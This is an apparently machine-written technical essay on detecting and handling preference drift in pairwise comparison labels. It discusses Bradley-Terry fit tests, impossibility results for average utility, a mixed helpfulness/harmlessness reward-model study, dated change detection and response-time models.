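Adding more options doesn't always help. If every utility changes sign halfway through collection, as in the earlier mixture of (4, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 4), the pooled labels look the same as if the labellers had been indifferent all along.

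The pseudo-true parameter depends only on the pooled frequencies, so undated labels are enough to estimate it. They are also enough to estimate the vote among periods if the labels for every pair come from the same mix of periods. Estimating the other two targets, average utility and current preferences, requires more information.

### Average utility without dates

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always rank options by average utility from comparison labels that depend on hidden context. This holds even with unlimited labels on every pair.

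The proof uses only two options and a hidden flip of a fair coin. Option $a$ always has utility 0. Depending on the coin, option $b$ has utility 3 or −1 in the first world, and 1 or −3 in the second. People always choose the better option, so $b$ wins half of its comparisons in both worlds. But its average utility is +1 in the first world and −1 in the second, so any single answer about which option is better on average is wrong in one of them.

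This example depends on people choosing without noise. With Bradley–Terry labels, $b$ would win 61% of the time in the first world and 39% in the second, so the labels would distinguish the two. But the theorem's conclusion still holds for these labels. A gap of 5 for 40% of the labels and −2 for the rest averages +0.8, yet it produces the same labels as a constant gap of −0.12.

Shirali and colleagues generalize the result to any continuous preference model, and they credit Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang with an earlier extension to Bradley–Terry. Their generalization also covers randomized methods and requires only that a method find the right ranking more often than chance. The number of labels the method needs may depend on the options' average utilities but not on how the utilities vary around those averages.

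In one of their three proofs, they multiply everyone's utilities by a large number $\gamma$, then add enough indifferent people that the original group makes up only $1/\gamma$ of the population. The average utilities stay the same, but the labels approach coin flips as $\gamma$ grows. If the average utility gap between two options is 1 and everyone initially agrees, the preferred option wins 55% of the pooled comparisons for $\gamma = 10$, 50.5% for $\gamma = 100$ and 50.05% for $\gamma = 1{,}000$. For any fixed number of labels, some $\gamma$ makes the data practically indistinguishable from coin flips. With $m$ options there are $m!$ possible rankings, and the method would have to output each of them with probability above $1/m!$ on the same coin-flip data. Those probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

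Another of their proofs keeps the pooled frequency constant. Suppose half the labellers choose an option with probability $\tfrac23+\tau$ and the other half with probability $\tfrac23-\tau$. The option wins two thirds of its comparisons whatever $\tau$ is, but its average utility gap rises from 0.69 at $\tau=0$ to 1.41 at $\tau=0.3$ and grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches one third.

Both proofs rely on very strong preferences, so we can learn more if we assume there are none. Suppose every gap is between −5 and 5. The lowest average gap that gives a pooled frequency of 69.0% is then 0.46, from a mixture of gaps of −5 and 1.76, and the highest is 2.58. Under this assumption, the average gap must be positive whenever the pooled frequency is above about 63%. The distortion bounds of Gölz and colleagues also depend on limiting the range of utilities.

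Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator minimizing a total loss over anonymous labels can consistently estimate the variance of the gaps, which measures how much preferences differ across people or periods. So undated labels generally can't reveal the size of a drift, just as they can't reveal the average gap.

### What a poor fit shows

With three or more options, some histories produce pooled frequencies that no fixed Bradley–Terry model can fit, because there are more frequencies than free utilities. For $m$ options, there are $(m-1)(m-2)/2$ more, and the model imposes that many restrictions on the frequencies. That is one restriction for three options, 36 for ten, and 8,128 for the 129 language models in the LLM Arena data. There are fewer restrictions if some pairs are never compared. If the compared pairs form a chain or a tree, there are none, and the model fits any frequencies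 between 0 and 1.

For three options A, B and C, the model requires the log-odds of A over B and of B over C to sum to the log-odds of A over C. In the pool of (4, 2, 0) and indifference, the two sides differ by 0.55. A standard test of fit at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting this with about 1,100 labels. The same test would need about 870,000 labels for the mixture of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4), because the difference there is under 0.03.

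Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on their eight datasets of games and votes. They split each dataset randomly in half and used the first half to calculate two extra features for each game in the second. They then checked whether these features improved the model's fit to the second half. If one fixed set of ratings had produced all the results, the features should improve the fit no more than expected by chance. The tests rejected the model on all eight datasets, with reported p-values of 0.001 for LLM Arena and below 0.0001 for the others.

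Some of these rejections are more convincing than others. For most datasets, the two features were the players' ratings from the first half. The difference between those ratings adds nothing, because the model can already fit any such difference. The researchers also randomly swapped the order of the two players, which cancels any systematic effect of the sum. As described, the test should therefore have little power, and its very large statistics may partly reflect how the researchers computed the fits. With these features, the test did not reject the model for LLM Arena or Hearthstone. For those two datasets, the researchers switched to products of learned numbers for the two players, which can represent circular results, and the test then rejected the model. Trying a second set of features makes a false rejection more likely, but a p-value of 0.001 is still small when doubled.

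A rejection means that no single set of fixed utilities produced the labels, but it doesn't say why. The frequencies in the three-option pool could come from:

- labellers who all held utilities of (4, 2, 0) and later became indifferent
- a stable population in which half hold (4, 2, 0) and half are indifferent
- identical labellers whose choice probabilities never change but don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

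The undated labels are the same in all three cases. Circular majorities don't show that preferences changed either, since disagreement between people can also produce them.

Tang and colleagues also ran tests that use the order of the games, including one whose additional features were the players' Elo ratings just before each game. With a step size of 0.08, this test rejected the model on all eight datasets. With a step size of 0.01, which gives less weight to recent games, it didn't reject the model for Renju (p = 0.23) or StarCraft (p = 0.12). Recent ratings should help predict results if skills drift, but they might also help when skills are constant, if the model is wrong and players' opponents change.

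For chess, the researchers compared the final Elo ratings with those from 100 random reorderings of the same games. The ratings from the real order were an outlier (p = 0.01). Shuffling removes trends both in skill and in who plays whom, so this test can't separate their effects.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one pool

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context with a reward model that gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, and predicts that $a$ beats $b$ with probability

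$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The explained variance is the variance of the means across responses, divided by that variance plus the average of $s^2$. A low value suggests that much of the variation in utility comes from something the model can't see.

They used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, in which labellers judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The pooled data don't record which criterion applied to each pair, much as comparisons pooled while preferences drift don't record the date. They also trained ordinary reward models and tested them on 187 prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, each paired with one safe and one harmful answer.

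| Training labels | Explained variance | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The explained variance was clearly lower for the combined labels, so the method did respond to the mixture. But the researchers could see the drop only because they also had the two sets separately. A second version of their model, which spreads each response's utility over ten fixed values, gave 0.63 and 0.53 for the separate sets and 0.41 for the combined labels. The 0.53 was for harmlessness labels alone, and it matches the first version's value for the combined labels. A developer with only a mixed pool would therefore not know whether 0.53 was low. A low value could also come from careless labelling.

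The mixture was also partly artificial, because the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the original criterion, it agreed with the human labels 63% of the time. The researchers relabeled the data because the original prompts for the two criteria were so different that a model could infer the criterion from the prompt. This suggests that if users' prompts change along with their preferences, a reward model may sometimes be able to partly infer the date from the prompts.

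A developer can use the estimated spread without knowing its cause. In the second version, scoring each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution reduced the share of prompts on which the harmful answer scored higher to 13.4%, with 66.2% accuracy on helpfulness. This score is a cautious target that differs from both the average utility and the utilities of any one period.

### Testing for a change between dated periods

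With dates, testing for a change is straightforward. Fit one Bradley–Terry model to each period and one to all the labels together, then compare their log-likelihoods:

$$\Lambda = 2\left[\ell_1(\hat\theta^{(1)}) + \ell_2(\hat\theta^{(2)}) - \ell(\hat\theta)\right].$$

Here $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the log-likelihoods of the two periods' labels, and $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of all the labels pooled. If preferences follow the model and don't change, $\Lambda$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom in large samples. For three options, it then exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time.

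In the example where preferences move from (4, 2, 0) to indifference, $\Lambda$ averages about 27 with 100 labels. Around 40 dated labels would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, whereas it would take 1,100 undated labels to detect only that the model fits badly. Dated labels can also reveal the complete reversal, which no number of undated labels could.

If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong within each period, the chi-squared approximation fails, but the analyst can compare the two sets of fitted utilities using sandwich standard errors. Those utilities may still differ just because people compared different pairs in the two periods. In Tang and colleagues' five-player example, the fit puts player 3 far above player 2 when only four pairs meet, but it would put player 2 first if all pairs met equally often. A company that switched from those four pairs to all pairs equally would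 find a highly significant change even though no win probability had changed. Comparing the win frequencies of the same pairs in both periods is safer and requires no model of utilities.

An analyst who doesn't know when preferences changed has to test many dates, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Twenty independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. *Monitoring procedure for parameter change in causal time series* (Bardet and Kengne, 2018) addresses this problem for data such as stock prices. Its procedure repeatedly compares a quasi-maximum likelihood estimate from historical data with estimates from recent data, and sets one threshold for the whole monitoring period.

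Bardet and Kengne leave the historical observations out of the updated estimate, and in their simulations this procedure detected changes faster than one that kept them. The same reasoning applies to preferences, since a large stock of old labels makes any fit that includes them slower to reflect a change. Bardet and Kengne derived their thresholds for time series, so an analyst would need new ones for comparison labels.

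When preferences change gradually, the moving window in *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* can replace the separate periods. With either method, dated labels can be used to recover the current utilities only if the people labelling at that time agree with one another. If they don't, the labels from each period reflect a mixture of preferences, and the impossibility results apply within that period.

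### Rater identities and repeated questions

Labels may change because people changed their minds or because different people did the labelling. Suppose one group chooses the more detailed of two answers 90% of the time and another group chooses it 30% of the time. If the first group's share of the labels falls from two thirds to one third, the detailed answer is chosen in 50% of all labels instead of 70%, even though nobody changed their mind. If each label is linked to the person who gave it, an analyst can check whether the same people's answers changed.

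Asking the same person the same question twice is even more informative. The table shows how often the two answers agree in three situations that all give an overall frequency of 69.0%. These rates hold if each period has the same number of labels and the two answers are independent given the person's preferences at the time.

| Situation | Agreement within a period | Agreement between periods |
|---|---|---|
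| Everyone has a gap of 0.80 throughout | 57% | 57% |
| Half of the people always have a gap of 2, the rest 0 | 65% | 65% |
| Everyone changes from a gap of 2 to a gap of 0 | 65% | 50% |

Agreement within a period shows whether the data contain a mixture of preferences at all, and comparing it with agreement between periods shows whether the mixture comes from differences between people or from changes over time. Labellers may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would raise agreement within a period and could look like drift.

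Two linked answers reveal only the mean and variance of the choice probabilities, which in general still don't determine the average gap. They are enough if we assume exactly two preference states with equal shares. In the last row, we could then work out from the agreement within periods that the two probabilities are 88% and 50%, but not which came first. If the shares are unknown, we need three linked answers. Shirali and colleagues similarly note that further assumptions might allow us to identify types of people even from anonymous data.

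### Response times

People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so response times contain information that the choices leave out. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds. The choices follow the logistic formula, and the average decision time is proportional to

$$\frac{\tanh(d/2)}{d/2}$$

when the thresholds are fixed. At a gap of 2 in either direction, decisions take 24% less time than at a gap of 0. If preferences reverse from +2 to −2, the pooled choices look like indifference, but the response times are too short. For long chatbot responses, reading time could easily hide a difference of this size.

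Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times in a transformer that infers a new person's preferences from a few examples. They report that response times make it possible to identify the person's reward coefficients, and that the method adapted better to new preferences on synthetic data and real human decisions.

The paper's theorem on adaptation from binary labels alone covers only a single-layer transformer that averages the labelled examples and applies a fixed linear transformation to the result, although the paper describes such adaptation as fundamentally impossible. If one person's labels follow a Bradley–Terry model with stable coefficients, an ordinary maximum likelihood fit recovers those coefficients from enough varied comparisons. Response times are more valuable when the labels come from a mixture, because even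 unlimited binary labels leave the gaps undetermined in that case.

### The scale of utility across periods

Even labels that record who gave them and when reveal only the product of the utility gap and the rationality coefficient $\beta$. If this product doubles for every pair, the labels can't distinguish stronger preferences from more careful answers. If it doubles for A–B but stays the same for B–C, preferences must have changed, as long as one $\beta$ applies to all pairs. Preferences must also have changed if the product changes sign, because $\beta$ is positive. Dated labels can therefore reveal the current ranking of the options without a common scale.

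Comparing two options' average utility across periods requires a common scale. Suppose two equal periods have measured utility gaps of +1 and −2, for an average of −0.5. If labellers were three times as careful in the second period, its gap is only −0.67 on the first period's scale, and the average becomes +0.17. The same dated labels are therefore consistent with either option having the higher average utility.

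The level of utility in each period is also unknown. Bong and colleagues set the utilities to sum to zero at every date, so their estimates wouldn't change if all the options improved equally. An equal improvement wouldn't affect the choice between options either, so comparison labels can't show whether people became more satisfied overall.

An analyst could fix the scale by repeating a comparison whose true gap is unlikely to change, such as one between a correct and an incorrect answer to a simple sum. If the measured gap for that pair doubled, the analyst would halve all the other gaps from that period. This assumes that labellers' care changed equally for simple sums and for matters of taste, which the analyst can't check from the labels alone.

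Response times could partly explain why the gap between two options' fitted scores changed. In the drift-diffusion model, a gap can double from 1 to 2 because the evidence is twice as strong, in which case decisions take 18% less time on average, or because labellers wait for twice as much evidence, in which case decisions take 3.3 times as long. But the model measures the strength of evidence relative to the noise in people's thinking, so if the noise changed too, the scale of the preferences would still be uncertain.
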